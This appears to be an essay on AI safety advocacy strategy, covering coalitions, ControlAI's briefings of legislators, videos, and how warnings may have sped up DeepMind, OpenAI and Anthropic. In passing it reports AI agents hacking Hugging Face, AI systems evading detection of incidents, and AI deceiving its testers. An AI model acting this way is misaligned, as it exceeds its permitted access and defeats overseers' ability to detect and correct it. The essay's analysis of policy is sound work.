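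Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published in spring 2026, makes a stronger case for recruiting ordinary people. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that Congress will pass AI laws anyway and that organised groups will shape them. Leicht fears that allies would push extinction off the agenda, but the public already ranks it last among worries about AI, so a larger coalition may be the only way to get it onto the agenda. This is a good reply to Leicht if specialists can't win alone. Leicht told Transformer that a huge gap separates the small community of insiders from everyone else, and admitted, "I don't have a solution to it."

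### How Leicht's predictions fared

Events in 2026 provided some test of each part of Leicht's argument, and he was partly right about policy demands. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department was ready to regulate them. Leicht had called that threshold unworkable a year earlier. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban.

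However, the head of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, so campaigners could keep the same slogan while officials updated the details. A British bill has no numerical threshold. It defines superintelligence by its ability to overpower or evade the authorities and so damage national security, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

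Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Campaigners could now point to real events, but they had no measure of success. A fall in reported incidents might mean that AI had become safer, that companies were hiding more of them, or that AI systems had become better at avoiding detection. Laws that require incident reports would make hiding harder, but would not reveal incidents that nobody had noticed.

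Other causes have not taken over so far. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, counts roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. About 33 restrictive measures passed, fewer than the 40 that Gage counted as going against the industry. Voters were mostly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, but members of Congress responded with bills about dangerous AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three that would each create a regulator to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, even though the fight over the moratorium was only 17 months earlier. None has become law, however, and Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that overriding a presidential veto would take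 67 senators and 290 representatives.

The evidence is less clear on whether organised campaigning discredits genuine support. The investor Marc Andreessen called efforts to communicate about AI risk "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money", yet legislators went on treating public concern as real. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But that question combined two issues, and other evidence suggests AI mattered less. Weeks before the election, the pollster David Shor ranked AI 22nd of 39 issues by importance, according to the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Much of the new concern followed the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, neither of which was a movement's work, so the legislators'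 response doesn't show how they would treat concern that a campaign had created.

Two incidents lend some support to Leicht's fear that activists would taint expert groups. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Separately, the Center for AI Safety parted with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, little more than two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would want to shut down AI development.

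These episodes did not shut experts out of politics. In autumn 2026 the heads of METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, testified to a Senate subcommittee. But senators were responding to the Hugging Face incident, and we can't tell whether they would have called on experts sooner, or trusted them more, without the activists.

### Coalitions around one demand

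Leicht wants groups that each represent a narrow section of the public. Encode, for example, can speak credibly for young people. PauseAI US instead organises around a particular demand. Its organising director, Felix de Simone, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. PauseAI can therefore bring together people who agree on little except a pause.

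A coalition of this second type works best when its demand does the same good whatever its supporters' motives. In July 2026 Republicans and Democrats co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to remain able to shut down their increasingly autonomous systems, according to Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*, a Turkish news report. A supporter who fears extinction, one who fears cyberattacks and one who distrusts technology companies would all get the same safeguard.

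Data centres are a less reliable basis for an alliance. Residents object to the cost and noise of a particular building, and a company can satisfy them by paying for its own electricity or building somewhere else. The residents would then have no reason to keep objecting, and their allies who fear extinction would have gained only a delay. Landes similarly argues that anger about data centres gives legislators leverage over where companies build and what they pay, but doesn't by itself produce agreement to ban the most advanced models.

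Advocates can therefore ask whether the industry could satisfy most of a coalition without making AI any safer. Leicht's example does badly on this test, because a company could obey a law against abusive images and still build an AI system that nobody can control. He expects narrow groups to provide "cloud cover and political muscle" in later fights, but gives no example of a group formed around one harm that went on to win a law to reduce catastrophic risk.

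### Recruiting students and AI researchers

Student groups reach far fewer people than a public campaign but ask more of those they reach. In the Centre for Effective Altruism's pilot for university groups, the number of highly engaged members more than doubled in 2025. This figure is the Centre's own and measures students' involvement, not the work they did afterwards.

Fellowships cost more per person but are easier to aim at a particular skill. The Frame Fellowship trains people for eight weeks to make videos about AI safety. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* advertises a similar scheme that would pay 20 people to work full-time for three months. Training programmes for alignment researchers have had far more applicants than places. One researcher recalls that one programme accepted 30 of 500 applicants and another 40 of 200. If such programmes are already full, finding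 more applicants does little good without more teachers.

If funders judge organisers by how many students they recruit, organisers also have a reason to pressure students. This is an example of hbesceli's complaint that effective altruism's leaders treat growth as the goal. A student who feels pushed towards a career may resist, as people do with forceful health messages, and then tell friends that the group is manipulative.

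AI researchers are harder to win over. One early proposal was to persuade everyone working to make AI more capable to work on safety instead, mainly through one-to-one conversations. A critic replied that a single machine learning conference had drawn more than 10,000 people in 2019, and that the field included hundreds of thousands counting engineers. The critic added that some prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on the arguments without changing their minds, and that others might find an organised campaign strange or even unethical and become more dismissive of the risk. A supporter answered that fewer than 1,000 people drive progress, so talking to them would be enough.

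The critic also questioned how much persuading a capabilities researcher to switch to safety would achieve. Suppose that each doubling of the people in a field produces the same amount of progress, and that 100,000 people work on AI's capabilities and 4,000 on safety. If one person switches, capabilities research loses 0.001% of its staff and safety research gains 0.025%. About 96% of the benefit then comes from adding a safety researcher, and the rest from slowing capabilities research. Recruiting an equally able student to safety would bring nearly the same benefit and is probably easier. Experienced researchers are still worth approaching if they would be much more productive than a student or could change how their company behaves.

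*The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* draws on a paper which found that trying to change people's beliefs works very badly when they know the subject well. Pointing them to something they already believe works better. This fits the Harvard talk, which did not win over the self-described experts. An advocate might do better to ask a researcher about a model's unexpected behaviour than to present the whole case for extinction risk. The proposal's supporters said that one-to-one conversations seemed to be working best, but they did not count how many researchers had changed jobs.

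### Briefing legislators

ControlAI has published more about its results than most advocacy groups. Its staff contact British legislators without an introduction, meet them to explain the risk from AI, and ask them to sign a statement. Signatories note that scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, say that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and ask for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

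In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza reports that 125 legislators had signed by May 2026, 93 of them in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff had held more than 160 meetings over 16 months, and about 48.5% of the legislators who were not already supporters signed after meeting them. ControlAI supplied much of the data. Its staff also helped found the group lgonza belongs to, a conflict of interest that lgonza declares.

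At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so more than a third of the signers probably came by another route, such as an email or a colleague's recommendation. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how this happened. She and her colleagues found the first ten supporters very hard to get, because nobody wanted to go first. They then added supporters steadily through briefings until they had 40 or 50. After that, supporters introduced them to other legislators and meetings became easier to arrange.

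She also says it would have been a mistake to drop the word "extinction" from the statement. ControlAI kept it, although staffers and MPs had warned that nobody would sign a statement containing it. After one parliamentarian asked what they could do about the problem, she learned to suggest a next step earlier in the conversation.

lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and puts it at or near the top for speed. The comparison flatters ControlAI. It signed up about 94 legislators a year, but only about 35 of those were members of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year. García Martínez also dates the first briefings three months earlier than lgonza does. Still, the People's Pledge had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press, while ControlAI started with no contacts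 and an issue that few legislators had heard of.

The conversion rate is also a poor guide to how legislators in general would react, because those who accept a meeting are probably more open-minded than those who ignore the invitation. ControlAI could learn more by choosing at random which legislators to invite first, then comparing what they say and sign over the following months with what those not yet invited say and sign.

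Signatures have led to parliamentary action, but not yet to a law. In March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed giving ministers the power to shut down data centres and AI systems in an emergency. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that the government did not endorse the idea. In September he introduced the bill ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs rarely pass without the government's support.

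Many legislators nevertheless went from calling for regulation to calling for a ban, the kind of change Leicht thought a popular movement could not make. ControlAI could explain the new demand to them in person, which would be impossible with millions of supporters.

Its main weakness is access to ministers. lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, compared with about one with ControlAI. Briefings may also work differently in other countries. Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*, says the organisation had briefed 279 legislators in all and more than 90 US congressional offices by March 2026. However, meetings alone do not show that anyone was persuaded.

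### A book and online videos

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* seems to have had its greatest political effect through a few readers. According to Zvi, it convinced Greg Casar that AI could cause extinction, and he later introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, who introduced the Senate bill, met Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026. After the Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation, Soares arranged to meet one representative in Washington, and about six came to ask how much time was left and what they should do.

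These stories come from people who wanted the book to succeed, and they leave out any politicians who read it and were unimpressed. They also don't show how much of the effect came from the book and how much from the incident. Plausibly, the book explained the danger to Casar, and the incident later gave him a reason to act. Books also have the advantage Vaughan saw, that readers get the reasons along with the conclusion.

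Video reaches many more people, but its results are harder to interpret. In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen published *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, which compares channels by

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (minutes watched × audience quality × fidelity × message alignment) ÷ cost.

The three quality factors are judgments about who is watching, how accurately the video explains the ideas, and how well its message matches what the assessors want people to hear. Cost can affect a channel's ranking more than quality does. One large animation channel ranked eighth with or without the quality adjustment because it had spent more than all the others combined.

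Mox, which was recruiting video creators, estimated that a dollar buys about 120 minutes of viewing. A reader calculated 228 minutes per dollar for a 27-minute film with 507,000 views. The reader guessed that the average viewer watched a third of the film, which gives a total of about 4.56 million minutes, and divided that by the $20,000 prize the film had won. The reader did not know what the film had cost.

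All these figures measure attention, but *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the goal is to get people to act. At 120 minutes per dollar, ten minutes of one person's time costs about eight cents. If one viewer in 500 then writes to a legislator, each letter costs about $42, but if only one in 5,000 does, the figure is about $420. A funder who doesn't know which rate is closer to the truth can't tell whether a video is good value.

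ControlAI counts actions as well as viewers. Its report lists 14 videos made with creators who together have more than 20 million subscribers. It also reports that more than 30,000 people used its online tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American legislators, but ControlAI doesn't report how many of those people came from the videos.

| Channel | What goes in | Whom it reaches | Known result | Type of evidence |
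|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Organisers' time | Students | 84 highly engaged members in a pilot | Self-reported |
| Talks with AI researchers | Specialists' time | AI developers | No count of career changes | Supporters' impressions |
| Briefings (ControlAI) | About 3 staff for 16 months | British legislators | 125 signatures | Self-reported |
| Constituents' emails (ControlAI) | Mailing list and online tool | British legislators | 5–10 signatures from over 10,000 emails | Self-reported estimate |
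| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Two authors and a tour | Readers, including politicians | At least one legislator persuaded | Anecdote |
| Online video (Mox) | One dollar | Viewers | About 120 minutes watched | Self-reported, attention only |

### When channels help or spoil one another

Emails from constituents seem to work much better alongside briefings than alone. lgonza estimates that more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's British subscribers directly produced only five to ten signatures, whereas about half of briefings produced one. This fits Leicht's claim that legislators discount messages that an organisation has arranged. However, García Martínez reports that emails made MPs more aware of the issue, so some of the signatures that followed briefings may also have depended on the emails.

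Public attention is also more useful when someone can tell politicians how to respond. The representatives who questioned Soares were already alarmed and wanted to know what to do next. ControlAI could answer such questions because it had drafted the British bill and advised on the American one. Without these proposals, legislators might have passed whatever was easiest.

Work in one channel can undermine work in another when audiences compare what they have heard. García Martínez warns against changing the message to please a political party, because people soon notice the inconsistency and everyone loses trust in the speaker. Working inside AI companies creates a similar problem. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said in a survey that if people very concerned about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong." A public campaign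 that calls AI companies reckless invites the same suspicion of every safety researcher who works for one.

Organisations can reduce the damage by keeping their staff, funding and public statements separate, though this is harder when they rely on the same few donors. Small groups can rarely turn money away. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that the group had funding only until mid-2026, although one reader was surprised by how successful it had been with MPs.

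Appealing to both parties makes it less likely that voters will treat AI safety as one side's cause, but advocates can still provoke backlash for other reasons. Sherman lost his job over remarks that had nothing to do with party politics. In a comment on *Shift resources to advocacy now*, its author overlooks this risk by claiming that bipartisan advocacy is harmless and will not backfire.

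## When warnings speed up AI development

A warning about AI can make the danger worse even if it convinces everyone who hears it. Advocates usually have to explain that AI could become immensely powerful before they can explain why it might be dangerous, and some listeners will want that power. Nanotechnology's early advocates had a similar problem when other researchers used the publicity for their own ends.

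Warnings could speed up AI development in three ways. They can attract founders and investors who would otherwise have ignored advanced AI. They can persuade governments that whichever country builds advanced AI first will dominate the rest. They can also draw talented people into safety work, and some of them later use what they have learned to make AI more capable.

### Karnofsky's advice on messages

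Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell, described the problem in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a January 2023 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He imagines someone trying to get a friend to worry about AI. The friend won't care about the danger without first believing that AI will be powerful, so the conversation starts with AI's power. But that is easier to understand than the danger, and the friend rushes to make sure the right people build AI first.

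Karnofsky says the friend has adopted the competition frame, in which the main question is who will build powerful AI first. He says he has seen this happen in several important cases but gives no examples. He would rather people used the caution frame, in which the main question is whether a rush to build it could leave everyone worse off. He worries most about national security officials, because he thinks they care a great deal about staying ahead of other countries and much less about dangers that threaten every country at once.

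He therefore advises against telling people only that AI will be enormously important, perhaps soon, or only that it is dangerous, without explaining how. Calling AI dangerous suggests that it is powerful, so it can have the same effect as calling it important. People with only a vague idea of the danger may also relax too early, when engineers have fixed the problem people imagined but not the real one.

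He preferred six other messages:

| Message | Why he wanted people to hear it |
|---|---|
| AI could turn on all humans, including its builders | Building it first would not make anyone safe |
| AI systems might deceive the people testing them | Good test results may be misleading |
| Developers should show that a system is safe before releasing it | The burden of proof should be on them |
| Alignment research benefits society | More people should respect and support it |
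| Companies may have to act in unusual ways | Commercial success and the public good can conflict |
| The world is not ready | People should feel cautious rather than excited |

A government that hears only that AI is a big deal has good reason to want it before other countries have it. If it also understands how alignment could fail, it knows that its own scientists might build a system with dangerous goals and fail to detect them in testing. Karnofsky wanted people to understand the argument well enough to defend it in a detailed discussion, which takes far longer than getting them to agree that AI safety matters. In 2023 he admitted that existing AI systems didn't really deceive people in the way he feared. Advocates can now cite the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 as a real example.

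Karnofsky had tried to follow similar rules in his earlier series of essays on AI. He called it "The Most Important Century" partly because he expected a century to excite ambitious people less than a shorter period would. He discussed misaligned AI before discussing how soon advanced AI might arrive, and he accepted podcast invitations but did not seek them. He wasn't sure he had judged all of this correctly.

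Karnofsky's advice is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it. Researchers running experiments with AI warnings have mostly asked the public about fear and regulation. To test his advice, they would have to give engineers or officials either a short statement of AI's importance or a full explanation of how alignment could fail, then ask them whether their own company or country should build AI faster.

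### Why people who understand the danger may still build

Some people accept the whole warning and build AI anyway, because they expect others to build it if they don't. Suppose that a company values being first to advanced AI at 100 units, would lose 100 if the AI escaped its control, and must spend 20 to build it. If *p* is the chance of losing control, its expected gain is

100(1 − *p*) − 100*p* − 20.

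A company that has heard only about AI's power assumes *p* is zero and expects to gain 80. That expected gain shrinks as *p* rises and reaches zero at 40%. A company that puts *p* at 50% expects to lose 20, so it has no reason to build.

Now suppose the company is sure that a rival will build the same AI, with the same chance of disaster, unless it gets there first. It would then face the loss of 100*p* whatever it did, so this term drops out of the comparison. Building is better than holding back by

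100(1 − *p*) − 20.

At a 50% chance of disaster, the company is now 30 units better off if it builds, and it has reason to continue until *p* reaches 80%. This optimistically assumes that a second competitor doesn't make a disaster more likely, though companies in a race may spend less time on safety. Even so, explaining the danger may not be enough, and advocates also need to convince builders that their rivals can stop.

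### DeepMind

Eliezer Yudkowsky helped DeepMind find its first funding. According to LittleSis, an online database of links between powerful people, he hosted an annual AI conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind in London with two others in 2010, met Thiel there and won his backing for the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

Yudkowsky probably didn't give DeepMind's founders the idea of building very capable AI. One of them, Shane Legg, had completed a doctoral thesis called *Machine Super Intelligence* in 2008. But without the conference, they would have needed another investor, and few people took seriously their goal of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental tasks at least as well as people. Sam Altman told Bloomberg that even in 2014, people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start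 an AGI project (Fortune, 2025). DeepMind might therefore have started later or stayed smaller.

The field would still have advanced without DeepMind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, notes that Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto made a decisive breakthrough in the same period. The warnings probably sped up DeepMind by an unknown amount and had less effect on the science.

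### OpenAI

The evidence that fear of AI led to more AI is strongest for OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and the company's own posts. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI. He thought it almost certainly couldn't, and that it would then be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI".

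Altman understood that AI could be dangerous, and his reasoning matches the example of the company with a rival. He wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement", and in November he planned bylaws that would require board approval before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk later said that he and his colleagues created OpenAI because they wanted a cautious approach and did not want one company or person to control AI.

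Competition soon took up much of the founders' attention. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. In February 2016 he told a colleague that without the best people they would "get whipped by Deepmind". A month earlier, a correspondent had warned him that OpenAI's plan to share its research might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, replied that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing helped with recruitment for now. The safety argument affected their plans for publishing research but did not change their decision to build AI.

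Altman has given Yudkowsky some of the credit. *Open AI Dangerous Technology* (2023), a blog post, quotes a tweet by Altman saying that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" and might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. According to Alton's *The end is nigh*, Altman also called him "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. The blog post suggests that Altman may have been trolling Yudkowsky, who said he had cried at night after OpenAI's creation.

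The tweet is poor evidence that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, since Altman was teasing an opponent and could hardly have compared him with everyone who had worked on AI. The 2015 emails mention Google and DeepMind but not Yudkowsky. He may still have influenced OpenAI indirectly. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on the theory of AI, credits him, and especially Nick Bostrom, with bringing long-term worries about AI into the mainstream media shortly before OpenAI began. He also helped DeepMind, the rival that OpenAI's founders feared, get funding.

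OpenAI might well not exist without the warnings. Barchart quotes Altman as saying "We got very close to not starting OpenAI", because AGI seemed a pipe dream and DeepMind seemed impossibly far ahead, so even a modest influence from the warnings could have settled the decision. But the people OpenAI recruited would probably have worked on AI anyway, since the emails describe competing offers from DeepMind, Google and Facebook. OpenAI clearly made the public and investors notice AI sooner. Without OpenAI, Google might have kept similar systems internal for longer, although somebody would probably have released a popular chatbot eventually.

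Concern about extinction isn't needed to explain OpenAI's later decisions. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out, Altman suggested releasing a small model before a competitor did. In an email that Willison quotes, he told the board that this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", a motive that an ordinary company might also have had.

Effective altruists also helped fund OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then helped run, gave it $30 million in 2016, a grant he discussed with Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. The grant was 3% of the $1 billion Musk wanted to announce, so it probably did less to speed up AI than the founders' money and reputations did.

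### Anthropic and other companies founded for safety

Anthropic's founders already worked in AI when they set up the company in 2021. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes another co-founder, Ben Mann, as a former OpenAI engineer. Without their concern about safety, most of them would probably have stayed at OpenAI or joined another developer. The warnings therefore did more to create a new competitor than to bring talent into the field, and that company now builds some of the most capable systems. *Pathways to AGI* reports Daniela Amodei's claim that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, can write code about as well as the company's top engineers.

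A focus on safety can also attract investors. Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later. By July 2025, the company had reached a valuation of $30 billion with only about 50 employees. Investors were probably paying for Sutskever's record as a scientist as much as for his views on safety, but his stated concern about the dangers of AI did not deter them.

People who defend such companies argue that AI development will continue anyway, so at least one careful developer should take part. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten made this case for OpenAI, saying that if it slowed down, others would not. Altman had used nearly the same argument in 2015 to justify competing with Google. The argument is good if a careful company makes safety discoveries that others adopt or sets rules that they follow, but not if it mostly makes its rivals hurry. Anthropic has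 probably had both effects, and it is hard to say which has been larger.

The same fear can also lead people to opposite conclusions. NonZero Newsletter notes that Yudkowsky wants AI progress to stop almost completely because he sees basically no chance of surviving superintelligence, while Altman seems to believe that researchers can find a way to align it. Repeating that AI could be catastrophic won't settle this disagreement, so advocates who want people to stop building need to explain why alignment may not be solved in time.

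### When safety training produces capabilities researchers

Training programmes can speed up AI development if their graduates work on making AI more capable. In the earlier example, capabilities research has 25 times as many people as safety research, so one recruit increases safety research by 25 times the percentage that one recruit increases capabilities research. If growing safety research by 1% does as much good as growing capabilities research by 1% does harm, a programme does net harm only if more than 25 of every 26 graduates end up in capabilities.

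That calculation counts all graduates equally, but one who founds a successful AI company could outweigh hundreds who do safety research. Funders should therefore worry less about how many graduates join AI companies than about what the most capable ones do there.

It can also be hard to tell safety research from capabilities research. A researcher who worked at OpenAI argued in 2023 that even safety specialists disagree about where to draw the line. He thought that requiring safety research to have no benefit for capabilities would stop it altogether, just as renewable energy research would stop if its researchers could emit no carbon. A critic replied that solving alignment too early would do no harm, whereas making AI more capable too early might. This is a good reason to judge a project by how much it helps safety and how much it helps capabilities, but not to abandon every project that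 helps both.

### The race between countries

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were already worried that people increasingly described AI as a race. They distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of a real race. The dangers they considered include developers cutting corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict between states. They also looked for descriptions of AI that would encourage cooperation. Race rhetoric can start a real race. If one government thinks another is racing, it speeds up, and the other then has a reason to do the same.

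Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the United States is taking this risk. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. In September 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Donald Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", two days after Dario Amodei had called for slower development. But Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence. They name three dangers of a race: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or humanity could lose control of AI. Only the third would make winning worthless, so a warning that leaves it out can easily become an argument for racing.

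One of the oldest arguments in AI safety has been used as a reason to speed up AI development. Rendall and colleagues cite both Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and a June 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the idea that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Bostrom used this idea to explain the danger, while Aschenbrenner included it in a chapter called "The free world must prevail".

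A warning can also describe a race in order to condemn it. "AI 2027", a fictional account of how superintelligence might arrive, has one ending in which people slow down and AI brings great benefits, and another in which they race and AI takes over. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* criticises it as speculative science fiction and quotes a passage in which the characters believe they must keep going or "catastrophically lose to China". An official who reads the story might want an agreement with China, or might only remember that China could win.

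But governments had other reasons to race. NDU Press (2019), which publishes American military research, quotes Vladimir Putin's claim that the country leading in AI "will be the ruler of the world", and notes that Xi Jinping had committed China to becoming the dominant AI power by 2030. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, DeepMind's AlphaGo helped drive Chinese investment in AI by beating the world champion at the board game Go. AlphaGo was a demonstration of AI's power rather than a warning about it, although Thiel's money had helped DeepMind get started.

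*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that American officials and AI companies also use the AI race to resist laws at home and to keep international agreements weak. When Senator Ted Cruz announced a hearing on AI in 2025, he said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". People have long made similar arguments about other industries, so Cruz did not need warnings about superintelligence to make his.

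### Whether silence would be safer

Karnofsky rejected the view that raising awareness of AI's dangers had done more harm than good by increasing investment. He thought that without those efforts dangerous AI might have arrived later, but almost nobody would have been working on the risks. He has personal reasons to prefer this conclusion. His wife is Anthropic's president, and he had joined its technical staff by August 2025, according to *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)* (2025), a podcast summary.

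Others add that if safety advocates keep quiet, people will hear only from enthusiasts. This was less true before 2015, when few investors or officials were listening to anyone about AGI and silence might have kept the subject obscure for longer, but it is clearly true in 2026. Marc Andreessen's manifesto begins "We are being lied to" and attacks people who say that technology destroys jobs or increases inequality (Fortune, 2023). Mark Zuckerberg wrote in August 2026 of the need to "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and OpenAI has called American leadership in AI critical. Officials will hear these arguments whatever safety advocates do. That gives advocates a reason to speak, but they can still choose their messages and leave out the claim that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world.

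A related reply is that AI is now so famous that one more warning will hardly affect investment. Some critics doubt this, including Grba (2025), an artist and scholar who argues that speculation about AGI's benefits and risks still drives the industry and feeds companies' rhetoric. For investors, though, the reply is mostly right. In 2015 a billion-dollar pledge was enough to launch OpenAI as a serious rival to Google, but by January 2025 OpenAI alone was worth about $157 billion. Investors can now try the products and read the sales figures, so they don't depend on warnings like Yudkowsky's to learn that AI might be powerful.

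The reply is much weaker for governments. A state that regulates AI companies, or buys from them, could still decide to build superintelligence itself, which would change far more than another investor would. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, its leaders have not yet made that decision. Advocates who brief officials should therefore spend less time on how powerful AI could become, which most officials have already heard about, and more on why the country that builds it might not be able to control it.

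## Messages and methods in four earlier campaigns

Advocates of AI safety often cite history when they argue about strategy. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement, claims that societies responded to existential risks when public opinion changed and forced institutions to act, and that experts' private conversations achieved much less. He wants people to take AI as seriously as they took nuclear weapons. Someone who favours a smaller movement can pick other examples. The four campaigns below used different methods and had very different results.

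| Campaign | Demand | Main speakers | Main channels | Who resisted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | Research on machines that build with single atoms | Eric Drexler | Popular books, press | Chemists | Money for nanotechnology, little for Drexler's version |
| Nuclear freeze | No new American or Soviet nuclear weapons | Arms researchers, doctors, clergy | Town meetings, referendums, marches | Reagan administration | A non-binding resolution and a disputed influence on later treaties |
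| Same-sex marriage | Legal marriage | Couples and their families | Courts, advertisements, referendums | Religious conservative groups | Legal across the United States in 2015 |
| Farmed animals | Less meat, or better conditions on farms | Animal advocacy groups | Appeals to individuals, pressure on companies | Food companies, farmers | Little change in diets, many more hens out of cages |

### Molecular nanotechnology

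The American engineer Eric Drexler wanted scientists to develop tiny machines, which he called assemblers, that would build objects by bonding atoms precisely. In his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, he predicted that assemblers could make almost anything the laws of nature allow. He also warned that machines able to copy themselves might spread out of control, a danger that became famous as "grey goo".

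In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) compared Drexler's field with cryonics, the practice of freezing dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them. He was looking for lessons that his employer, Open Philanthropy, could apply to research on the risks of AI. Both fields grew very slowly. Advocates in both courted the general public before they had done much scientific work, and were dismissive of the scientists closest to them, chemists for Drexler's field and cryobiologists for cryonics. Those scientists resented the publicity, and some wrongly suspected it was bringing in a lot of money.

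Established scientists then tried to keep the newcomers out. One cryonicist, who may be biased, says that cryobiologists changed their societies' bylaws to exclude people like him and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Drexler lost control of the word "nanotechnology", which he had made popular. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and its annual budget grew from under $500 million in 2001 to about $1.5 billion by 2008. Nearly all of the money went to chemistry and materials science unrelated to Drexler's assemblers.

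In December 2003 *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist. Smalley argued that assemblers could not work because their "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Smalley also accused Drexler's circle of frightening children with stories about self-copying machines. Researchers who depend on public money have a reason to distance themselves from a colleague who says the research could destroy the world.

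Muehlhauser's summary simplifies the history. Drexler did try to persuade scientists in their own terms. He published a technical paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 1981, five years before his popular book, and a detailed technical book in 1992. However, far more people learned of his ideas through the popular book and the press.

Another, simpler explanation for Drexler's failure is that assemblers may be impossible to build. Coefficient Giving's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible. In 2006 America's National Research Council had concluded that nobody could yet predict how well such systems might perform. If assemblers can't work, more tact would have won Drexler friends but would not have made the technology possible. Muehlhauser accepts that infeasibility might explain the whole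 failure, and says he is very uncertain whether the advocates' behaviour made any difference.

DNA nanotechnology, which builds structures out of strands of DNA, took the opposite route. The chemist Ned Seeman worked on it in the laboratory for about twenty years with little attention, until his results in the early 2000s were good enough to attract many other research groups. But what he was attempting also turned out to be possible, so his success doesn't show that Drexler was wrong to write for the public.

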